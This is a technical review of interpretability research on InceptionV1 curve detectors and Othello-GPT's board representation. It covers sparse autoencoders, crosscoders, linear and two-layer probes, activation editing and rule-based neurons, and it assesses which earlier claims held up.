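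Some of the directions explained neurons that the Distill team could not describe. Neuron 44 in the second layer had no category in the 2020 catalogue. The SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and more complex stripes. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE separated this into a feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

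She then repeated the Distill team's test with drawn curves of varying orientation and radius, recording the responses of both neurons and SAE features. Some features responded almost exactly like the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between those the known neurons preferred. The network represents these curves as combinations of neurons, so they could not have been found by looking at one neuron at a time.

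Neuron 359 of mixed3b is one of the "double curve" neurons that the Distill team credited with helping to fill the gaps. Gorton's SAE split it mainly into two single-curve detectors, one for each orientation, and another double-curve detector.

The third feature responded to both curves, but a good SAE should separate them completely if superposition explains why the neuron responds to both. Gorton suspected that the feature was an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

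A small example shows why this supports her suspicion. Suppose a left-facing curve activates neurons A and 359 at strength 1 each, and a right-facing curve activates neurons B and 359. An SAE could represent the left-facing curve with one direction for A and another for 359, at a total strength of 2, or with a single direction that combines A and 359, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The combined direction incurs a smaller penalty, and the difference grows as the penalty is weighted more heavily. The SAE then uses the separate direction for 359, which would look like a double-curve detector, less and less. Shrinkage alone would make all strengths smaller, so the growth of the single-curve features is the more informative part of the result.

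The trend is still based on three SAEs, and later work on GPT-2 small found that different SAEs can divide the same model into different features. Gorton's result makes it likely that neuron 359 combines two separate curve features, but it doesn't establish that her dictionary is the only correct one.

### Families and branches

The Distill team had sorted neurons into families by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, looked for families automatically. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from one shared list of feature strengths. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers use crosscoders to follow features across a network's layers or to find features that different models share. Gorton used one on 32 versions of the same photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images).

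Her crosscoder used mixed3b's activations for the original photograph to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each feature therefore had 32 directions, one for each version, which together describe how the network's response changes when the image is rotated or flipped. To compare two features, she rearranged one feature's directions to correspond to each possible rotation or flip and kept the best match. Two curve features that differ only in angle therefore count as nearly the same.

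When Gorton plotted the features on a map that placed similar ones together, they formed clusters that largely matched the families from 2020. Features from an ordinary SAE produced a much less distinct pattern. The crosscoder also showed each feature's symmetry. Curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree turn, while line features also matched themselves after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down.

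Gorton's comparison ignores rotation, so it was almost certain to group curves at different angles together. But it did not force curves to separate from lines or boundaries, so that separation is evidence for the hand-made families. It can still be unclear where a family ends. In one cluster, features ranged gradually from angular to curved.

Features can also show whether the branches of a layer specialise, which *Branch Specialization* had judged by counting neurons. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using all branches of a layer at once. His SAEs keep the 32 largest feature strengths on each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. He then measured how much of each feature's direction lies in the neurons of one branch.

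*Branch Specialization* had suggested that the 5 by 5 branch of mixed4a specialises in complex shapes, and Bozoukov found features there that were consistent with this. In the next two layers, the 5 by 5 branch mainly held features for animals in particular poses or parts of the image. In mixed4d and mixed4e, it held features for particular kinds of animals, such as dog breeds. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in the 1 by 1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit through the 5 by 5 branches of three layers, from features for animals facing left and right to features for animal faces, and then to features for dogs' legs and white fur.

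The size of the effect is hard to judge. Bozoukov counts one feature in mixed4c as specialised because about 40 percent of its length, or norm, lies in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. A direction spread evenly over the layer would have 12.5 percent of its squared length in that branch, but about 35 percent of its ordinary length, because the square root of 0.125 is about 0.35. So 40 percent is strong specialisation if measured by squared length, but almost none if measured by ordinary length. Bozoukov doesn't compare his figures with an even spread.

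He also gives examples instead of a full list of features, and he used Lucent without mentioning Gorton's correction. His results therefore extend the 2021 finding to deeper layers only tentatively, and they may describe the altered copy of the network.

### One continuous curve

The additional curve detectors made it unclear how many there are. Ten neurons cover some orientations, SAE features cover others, and a larger dictionary might divide the range of orientations more finely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Structuring Sparsity* that all of these detectors are readings of one continuous object. Nick Cammarata, first author of *Curve Circuits*, is a co-author.

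When a curve turns through 360 degrees, the activations it causes change smoothly and return to where they started. They trace a closed loop in activation space, and each point on the loop stands for one orientation. In the simplest such loop, a curve at angle θ produces the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ). A detector for curves at angle φ can take a weighted sum of these numbers:

cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

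The sum is largest when the curve's angle equals the detector's angle, φ. Ten detectors with ten values of φ would therefore all use the same two numbers, and so would any detectors at angles in between. Fel and colleagues found that InceptionV1's representation has additional Fourier modes, which are components such as cos 2θ that repeat more than once in a full turn. These allow sharper distinctions between neighbouring angles.

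A standard SAE has to cut such a loop into separate directions. Fel and colleagues built a tool that learns groups of directions and activates only a few whole groups at a time. An active group can combine its directions freely, so a group of two can represent every point on the simple loop above. They first tested the tool on artificial data made by adding points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. It recovered between 93 and 97 percent of the variation in each shape, while a standard SAE recovered about 53 percent.

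That test favours the new tool, because the researchers built the data from the kind of shapes the tool is designed to find. Their results on DINOv3, a much newer image model, are better evidence that real networks contain such shapes. In DINOv3, groups of directions described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and a typical concept needed two to four dimensions. In 2024, Gorton had already pointed to signs of a continuous curve representation in InceptionV1, and other researchers have described some features of GPT-2 small as curved surfaces.

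If Fel and colleagues are right, the network represents an angle, and the number of curve detectors depends on the tool used to find them. The ten neurons and Gorton's additional features would all be real.

### The four curve claims

The Distill team had made four claims about its ten curve neurons in 2020, and the later work affects each of them differently.

The causality claim, that curves themselves excite the neurons, still holds. The experiments in Tübingen weakened the evidence from optimized images, but the earlier test with drawings did not depend on those images. Gorton repeated that test on a corrected copy of the network and found that the same neurons responded to curves. Her SAE, which had no access to the team's labels, also learned features that closely match those neurons.

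Gorton varied the radius of the curves she drew, and her results support the claim of generality across curve sizes. She did not vary colour, brightness or texture in the same way, so the claim of generality across those properties still depends on the original experiments.

Later work extends the family claim. The ten neurons do belong to a family of curve detectors at different orientations, but the family has more members, some of which are combinations of neurons. The stronger claim in *Zoom In*, that the ten neurons cover the full 360 degrees, was already false according to the team's own measurements. If the family forms a continuous loop, a single angle would be a better unit for describing it than any list of detectors.

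Purity, the claim that the neurons have no meaningful second function, is the hardest to grade because nobody in this later work tested it directly. The closest outcome is "upheld", on weak evidence. Gorton's SAE split neurons 359 and 376 into several features, whereas it learned features that closely match the known curve neurons. But she established that match with drawings of curves, which cannot show whether the neurons also respond to something else. A direct test would list every SAE feature that makes substantial use of each of the ten neurons and check whether any is unrelated to curves. It might also explain the 45 percent of 3b:379's average activation that came from images the Distill team's labeller had not counted as curves.

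Gorton described her study as a very early report. She believed her examples were representative of a general trend but did not try to show this systematically. She did not report what share of SAE features are interpretable, and she showed only some of the new curve detectors. Those she showed fill several of the gaps, but not necessarily all of them. She also did not remove any of the new features to see whether the network's classifications changed. Her results show that the missing curves are present in mixed3b's activations, but not whether later layers use them.

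## Othello-GPT, 2022 to 2023: from a nonlinear to a linear board representation

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to find out whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence learns anything about the process that produces the sequence. Such a network might continue games legally by tracking the board or by relying on a long list of correlations between moves. It was unlikely to have memorised whole games, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5 still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

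### Probing for black and white

To look for a representation of the board, they trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. A short program can work out the true board from the moves, so the predictions were easy to check. About 53 percent of squares were empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would have been wrong about 47 percent of the time.

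They tried both linear and two-layer probes. The two-layer probes computed a set of weighted sums, replaced the negative ones with zero, and then took weighted sums of the results. The error rates after the seventh of the eight layers were:

| Network | Linear probes | Two-layer probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

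The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and their error never fell below 20 percent in any layer. Even that error rate overstates how well they could identify the colour of a disc, because it includes empty squares. Their best error on the synthetic model was 20.4 percent. If they recognised every empty square, all of those errors fell on the 47 percent of squares with discs, so they got the colour of about 43 percent of discs wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Garg (2026) calculated in *How High Is 0.6?* that assigning each disc the colour of the player who placed it, and ignoring all later flips, does about as well as the linear probes.

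The two-layer probes did far better on the trained networks. They failed on the untrained control, so training must have added something they relied on. Chance doesn't explain the results either, because when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, the standard deviation of each error rate was at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its board representation to choose moves, Li and colleagues changed one square in that representation. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the residual stream in small steps, each making the probe more confident that E6 held a black disc, and then let the network continue from the changed activations. If the network uses the representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

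Editing after a single layer was not enough, because later layers still had access to unedited information about the earlier moves. In one example, the next layer changed the square back. The team repeated the edit after every layer from a chosen starting point. Starting at layer 4 worked best, because earlier layers did not yet contain a reliable board and later starts left too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

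They scored the edits by counting errors. If four moves are legal on the edited board and the network's top four predictions include three of them, it has missed one legal move and included one illegal move, which counts as two errors. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Since errors come in pairs, at least 94 percent of the edited positions had none. The team also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them by memorizing similar games. The average on those boards was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit.

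Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, that this representation affects its moves, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The nonlinearity was a problem for interpretability because many tools, including linear probes and SAEs, rely on the assumption that a network stores each feature along a direction in activation space. Othello-GPT, a simple network, seemed to store its most important information in some other form and to compute with it successfully.

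Before anyone had settled whether the board representation was linear, Olah predicted that it was, and that the two-layer probe was doing its own computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

### A neuron that depended on whose turn it was

In March 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that Olah was right. Nanda used the weights that Li and colleagues had released for their synthetic model, and got his main results in about 20 hours.

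He started with the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made the square C0 illegal (he numbers columns from 0). Then he used activation patching to find which parts of the network were responsible for the change in C0's score. Restoring one neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, to its original value recovered 75 percent of that change.

Nanda then looked at the positions that activated this neuron most strongly. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the colours the other way round. Within a game, the neuron switched between the two patterns on alternate moves. This makes sense if the neuron responds to ownership. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, and a player can move to C0 if the opponent has D1 and the player has E2, so the colours required depend on whose turn it is. His notes at the time read, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

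He tested the idea by training a linear probe only on positions where black was about to move, and it was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked fairly well on white's turns when he swapped its answers for black and white, though it was less accurate in the corners. In both cases the network was representing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

His evidence that the network uses these directions was weaker. He edited a handful of positions by reversing the activation along one direction. The first attempt worked immediately, but others needed a larger change or an edit in a different layer, and newly legal moves often got lower scores than moves that were already legal. He had also left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made his probe's task easier than that of Li and colleagues.

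### Why a linear probe could not find the colours

A disc's color can be computed by multiplying two numbers. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m × t is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

| About to move | Owner of the disc | m × t | Colour | max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) |
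|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (t = +1) | Mine (m = +1) | +1 | Black | 2 |
| Black (t = +1) | Yours (m = −1) | −1 | White | 0 |
| White (t = −1) | Mine (m = +1) | −1 | White | 0 |
| White (t = −1) | Yours (m = −1) | +1 | Black | 2 |

Suppose the network stores m and t, each along its own direction, and a linear probe has to recover the colour. The probe computes a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + k, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two rows with black discs, the sum is a + b + k and −a − b + k. Both must be positive, so their total, 2k, must be positive. In the two rows with white discs, the sum is −a + b + k and a − b + k. Both must be negative, so their total, which is also 2k, must be negative. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions, so more training data would not help.

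A two-layer probe can solve the problem with only two intermediate sums, m + t and −m − t. Replacing negative values with zero and adding the results gives 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one, as the last column of the table shows. Nanda suspected that the probes in the 2022 study had learned something like this, but he decided that taking one apart to check would be too much trouble, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

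The algebra also explains why his probe worked. On black's turns t is always +1, so colour and ownership are the same, and a linear probe can read either. On white's turns they are opposites, so the probe worked again once he swapped its answers. Li's linear probes had to handle both kinds of turn at once.

Absolute colour is of little use to the network, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that stores whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent can therefore apply the same rules on every turn.

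### The systematic test

Nanda then worked with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg on a more careful study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They again used the original synthetic model, and trained linear probes on positions from both players' turns, labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". These were the accuracies in each probe's best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
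|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of each square at that point in the game) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe did slightly better than the two-layer probe had with the old ones. The comparison between the two linear probes, which used the same network and the same form but different labels, is stronger evidence than the study's control on an untrained network. The control's accuracy was at most 37 percent, which is strange because a probe should be able to do better by always answering "empty".

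Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also repeated the editing experiment on 1,000 positions. They added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, whereas the older method adjusted the activations in many small steps. When they changed a disc's owner, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried, the network made 0.02 errors with the linear method and 0.11 with the older one.

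The two methods were about equally good at changing a disc's owner, so the success of the 2022 edits was not evidence that the representation was nonlinear. In any single position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing its owner, and the 2022 method could have been editing the linear representation.

Other parts of the network also distinguish the two players. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves. This evidence does not depend on a probe, so the choice of labels could not have produced it.

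Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in networks they trained themselves. In their eight-layer network, linear probes reached 99.5 percent accuracy with the new labels and at most 75.8 percent with the old ones. They also found attention heads that followed one player's moves. These networks had different weights from the original, but the matching results make it unlikely that the original's linear board representation was an accident of one training run.

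Their smallest networks show why editing experiments are necessary. In a network with a single layer, a linear probe could still read much of the board, but editing the board representation had no clear effect on the predicted moves, so the network did not seem to use the information the probe found.

### What was wrong in 2022

Using a simpler method on the same weights, the later study confirmed that the board can be read from the synthetic model and that it affects the model's moves. The study also confirmed that linear probes cannot read black and white, with almost the same poor accuracy as before. But it refuted the conclusion that the representation is nonlinear.

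That last verdict is harsher than Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's. They wrote that their results do not contradict the earlier ones, and that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which features the researcher considers natural. Wattenberg gave the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT does represent absolute colour nonlinearly.

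This point about colour is fair, but the 2022 claim was about the board. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine the complete board, and the rules for legal moves depend on ownership. The attention heads and neuron 1393 also track ownership, so the new labels are not just a preference.

The mistake came from the choice of labels, since linear probes of exactly the same form succeeded once the labels changed. The more powerful probes made the mistake harder to notice because they worked well even with the wrong labels, so the team had little reason to try others. The control on the untrained network could not reveal the mistake because it showed only that a two-layer probe cannot work out the whole board by itself. Such a probe could still multiply two stored features, which is much easier.

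Nanda found better labels by studying a neuron before he trained a probe, and he was lucky that the neuron had such a clear pattern. His result concerns only the synthetic model. None of these studies repeated the test on Li's championship model, where even the two-layer probes made many more errors than on the synthetic one. Later work generally starts from the new labels. One example is *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), which looks for structure that different squares share.

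### Moves that come before the board

If the network computes the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked this by applying their probes after every layer and recording the first layer where all 64 squares were correct. They also applied the network's final output step after every layer and recorded the first layer where the top predictions were all legal.

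Early in the game, the complete board usually appeared before the correct moves. From about move 30, halfway through, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The network might not need every square, so the researchers tried two easier standards. The pattern remained when they required only 90 percent of the board to be right, and when they checked only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

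They suggested that the network uses a simpler method for late positions. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so information about which squares are empty and a little about their surroundings may be enough to predict a legal move. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. The network may represent the board less accurately because it has this shortcut, or it may have learned the shortcut because its representation of the board was already inaccurate.

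The network still used its board representation in these positions. When the researchers edited the representation after move 30, the network made 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network may therefore make a quick prediction in the early layers and use the board representation to correct it later. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to their own network worked mainly in the early game and the middle layers, and suggested that the network might rely on surface statistics in late positions. But they edited only one layer at a time, and Li's experiments had shown that later layers can undo a single edit, so the weaker effect might come from their method.

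## Othello-GPT, 2024 to 2026: how the board is computed and stored

By the end of 2023, researchers knew that the synthetic model represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that editing this information changes the predicted moves. They did not know how the model computes the board from a list of moves. It has only eight layers, too few to replay the game and update the board after each move as a person would, which can take 60 steps. It also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, which attention heads in earlier layers cannot read.

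### A rule in a single neuron

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggested that the model combines many independent rules that each cover a few squares and are usually right. They could not rule out that it also has a single compact procedure. They read the board with the probe directions Nanda had found, so their results concern the synthetic model.

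A filled square never becomes empty again, so to compute whether a square is empty, the model only has to detect whether the square's token has appeared. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note, traces this computation to layer 0 (these studies number the layers from 0 to 7). The latest token marks the square just played, and some of the layer's attention heads pass the same information on to later positions.

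Ownership is harder to compute because discs change colour. Another companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one example from early in a game. After layer 0, the probe gave roughly equal odds that the disc on C4 was "mine" or "yours", but after layer 1 it correctly classified the disc as "yours". Neuron 421 in layer 1 accounted for about 37 percent of this shift. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4, three squares in a line, towards "yours". About 60 percent of the neuron's activation came from the move just played, at A4, so that move, acting through this neuron, explains about 22 percent of the shift (0.37 × 0.60).

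The neuron's rule is a sensible guess. Whoever has just played at A4 is now the opponent of the player about to move, so any discs that the move flipped are "yours". If B4 and C4 hold discs, the move may well have flipped them. But it may instead have trapped discs in another direction. The note checks the rule in 50 games:

| After the move at A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "yours" | 37 | Active, and right |
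| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Silent, and right |
| B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | Active, but wrong |

In five of the six silent cases, B4 was empty. Neuron 377 in layer 0 is active when A4 is played before B4, and it suppresses neuron 421. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch neuron 377 off. The note does not trace the sixth case, in which C4 was empty. In the seven wrong cases, later layers had corrected the board by layer 4.

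This is detailed evidence for one rule, but most of the original shift had other causes. Two more neurons that push squares near A4 towards "yours" caused part of the shift, as we would expect if the model adds up many overlapping rules.

### Copying discs and flipping them

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested rules of this kind on a larger scale. He proposed that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. To test this, he kept only the parts of the residual stream that the account needs and compared the resulting attention output with the real one. The probe gave the same owner in both cases for 82 percent of discs. Maar considers the account a rough approximation.

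If attention copies the old board, the MLP layers only have to add the new disc and flip the trapped ones. Maar looked for neurons that each respond to one kind of flip, defined by its direction, the number of discs and the square where the line ends. Two examples he examined by hand fitted this idea. For each move, he then ablated every MLP neuron in a layer except those matched to a flip that the move caused. The remaining neurons reproduced the model's flips no better than ablating the whole layer did, except in later layers, where his criterion left many neurons intact.

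Maar called this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis. He had tested only one family of rules, his criterion for matching neurons to rules may have been too loose, and he could not rule out a programming error. Still, the evidence that the model computes the board with local rules comes from a few well-studied neurons, and the one attempt to generalise from such examples failed.

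### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The evidence for rules is stronger in the later layers, which use the board to predict moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, one for each possible combination of square, direction and length of trapped line. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that are active exactly when at least one of a set of patterns for the same move is present.

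They scored each neuron by its F1, which combines precision (how often the pattern is present when the neuron is active) with recall (how often the neuron is active when the pattern is present). A perfect detector scores 1. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75 percent of the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 91 percent. The 1,036 patterns include 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. Excluding these raises the coverage from 91 percent to about 98 percent.

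Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percent and barely affected other moves. In layer 7, ablation raised the probability by 15 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last layer evens out the predictions. Moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best prediction gives all legal moves the same probability.

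They also found "clock neurons", which respond mainly to the number of moves played. Corners and edges are more often legal late in the game, so the move number alone helps predict legal moves. These neurons might contribute to the shortcut that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspected in late positions.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. One path through a tree might be "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", the pattern Nanda found by hand in 2023.

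In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 percent. This share may be an underestimate, since four questions cannot capture a rule with five conditions. Neurons with simple rules were most common in layers 5 and 6. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they used the neurons' average activations instead.

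They also tested whether the trees identify the right neurons for a particular pattern. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They ablated the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

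| Effect on the move's probability | Ablated pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Positions where it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Positions where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The ablation had a larger effect on the intended pattern by every measure, but the ratio ranged from two to ten. In about two-thirds of positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability after the ablation, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The results were weaker with the 12 playable squares around the centre included.

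### Many rules or one algorithm

A large collection of local rules can still be an exact algorithm. A commenter on Lin's post gave the example of a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each part checks a few digits, and no part looks like addition, but together they always give the right sum. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the checks.

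The neurons for legal moves may pass this test, because all 1,036 patterns follow from a single sentence in the rules of Othello. Neuron 421 passes less clearly, since its rule is sometimes wrong and later layers have to compensate. "Bag of heuristics" is therefore a better name for how the model computes the board than for how it predicts moves, even though researchers have much more evidence about the neurons that predict moves.

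### What sparse autoencoders found and missed

In all of these studies, researchers knew in advance that they were looking for squares and their owners. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without a list of features to find, so Othello is a rare case where researchers can check whether an SAE finds features they already know are there.

One team tried this in early 2024 on a network it had trained itself, with the same architecture as the synthetic model but much less training. The network's top prediction was illegal 5 percent of the time. Linear probes could detect 180 of the 192 combinations of a square and a state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), all except the 12 for the centre squares. The team trained an SAE with 1,024 features and checked whether any single feature could detect a combination as well as a probe could. A feature passed if it was more active on a random board with the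 combination than on a random board without it more than 90 percent of the time.

Only 9 of the 180 properties had such a feature, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. The team later raised the number to 33 by using an earlier layer and a more flexible SAE. Another group reported very similar results from layer 6 of the original synthetic model, so weak training of the network probably wasn't the main problem.

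An SAE can miss what a probe finds easily because the two are trained differently. A probe is trained on boards labelled with the right answer, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations and keep the total strength of its features low. Late in a game, one feature per disc would mean dozens of active features. If five neighbouring discs often have the same owner, using one feature for all five lowers the total strength, as combined directions did in Gorton's SAEs for InceptionV1. The 2024 team found such a feature, which was active when F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6 all held white discs.

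Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to score SAEs in a way that allows for such combinations. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello and another 500 on a chess model. For Othello, they used the original synthetic model and took activations only from positions where white was about to move, so that "white" and "mine" meant the same thing. They calculated two scores:

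- Coverage takes each combination of a square and a colour, finds the single feature that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of those features.
- Board reconstruction uses every feature that is right about some square at least 95 percent of the time when active. It combines their answers and compares the resulting board with the real one.

Suppose a square holds a white disc on 50 boards, and each of five features detects it on a different ten of them with no false positives. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33. Coverage for that square is therefore 0.33. But each of the 50 boards activates one of the five features, so reconstruction is perfect.

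| Method, on Othello | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the synthetic model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the synthetic model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the best SAE's features encode nearly the whole board, though few of them correspond to one particular square. This is a much better result for SAEs than 9 out of 180. But Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 games with known boards to learn what each feature meant. Someone who did not already know that the squares mattered could not have found that out with this method.

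*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also compares the two tools on an Othello model and argues that SAEs are better suited to features that combine several properties. That conclusion is compatible with the low coverage score, which penalises an SAE for learning combinations.

SAE features can also be useful without a description of each one. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the synthetic model's activations shifted from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked them correctly about 68 percent of the time using raw activations, and 75 percent using the best of eight kinds of SAE.

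### Tracing circuits between features

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how SAE features activate one another. They trained their own much smaller network, with six layers and 1.2 million weights. They report that their SAEs found every type of feature that probes had found. This does not conflict with the result of 9 of 180, because a type counts as found even if the SAEs find only a few features of that type.

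He and colleagues split each feature's activation into contributions from earlier features, rather than ablating features. This is simple for attention, whose output is a weighted sum once the attention pattern is fixed. MLP neurons are nonlinear, so the team approximated them by holding part of each neuron's calculation at its actual value. To check the method, they compared the five most important contributors it found for each of 180 features with those found by patching. On average, 68 percent of the contributors picked by either method were picked by both.

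In one game, an attention head copied a disc's owner from the current player's previous move. Another head copied from the opponent's move and swapped the labels, since a disc that was "mine" at move 7 is "yours" at move 8. Elsewhere, the MLP layer acted like an "and" operation, activating a feature for a flipped disc in the middle only when three features for discs in a row were all active.

These circuits resemble Maar's account, in which attention copies the board and MLP layers handle flips. But they come from selected examples in a different network, and the three largest contributors to the attention feature explained only a small part of its activation. He et al. do not claim to have explained the whole network.

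### Directions built from shared parts

In the linear account of 2023, each square has its own directions, with no connection between them. Singh and colleagues tested whether the synthetic model also stores a second copy of the board. They removed their probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent. That is oddly low, like the figure for the untrained control in 2023, but the new probe clearly found no usable copy, though a nonlinear one could still exist.

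In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether the directions for different squares share parts. They trained a new kind of probe on the synthetic model. It learns a list of numbers r for each square, a list f for each state, and a linear map that turns the residual stream into a table of numbers, B. The score for square s being in state c is

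score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

Suppose the squares A1 and A2 have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "mine" and "yours" also have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). If A1 is "mine" and A2 is "yours", the table is

B = [1 0; 0 1],

where the first row is for A1 and the first column is for "mine". The score for A1 being "mine" is 1, and the score for A1 being "yours" is 0. The list for "mine" works for both squares, and the list for A1 works for both states. Paul Smolensky proposed this scheme, a tensor product representation, in 1990. The lists can also be shorter than the number of squares, in which case the squares overlap in the table.

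With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe reached 99 percent accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, but most of this saving comes from redundancy in the linear probes rather than from shared structure. A linear probe's prediction depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions per square would give the same predictions as three. Linear probes with two directions per square would have 65,536 weights, only about 14 percent of which the new probe saves.

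The geometry of the lists is better evidence. The probe received no information about which squares are adjacent, but about 60 percent of the squares whose lists were most similar to a given square's were its neighbours. The row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their lists were. The figure was 24 percent when random codes for the same boards replaced the model's activations. The tendency of neighbouring squares to have related states in ordinary games therefore explains some of the geometry but not all of it.

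The new probe is consistent with the linear account. Combining a square's list with a state's list through the linear map gives an ordinary direction, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that these directions closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. Both kinds of probe also worked well for editing the board. Because their directions are so similar, the edits cannot show whether the model represents position and ownership separately, and the researchers do not claim that it does. A later component that used a square's position regardless of who owns the disc would be better evidence of separation. The neurons that activate for legal moves mostly depend on particular squares in particular states, which the 192 separate directions describe just as well.

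### What happened to the earlier claims

The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours" still holds. Tensor product probes express the same directions through shared parts, but the gain is modest and may reflect the probe's design as well as the model's.

Lin's and Singh's findings extend the claim that the model uses its board representation to choose moves. The neurons they describe provide a mechanism for much of how the model gets from the board to a move, although the legal move often keeps a substantial probability when those neurons are ablated.

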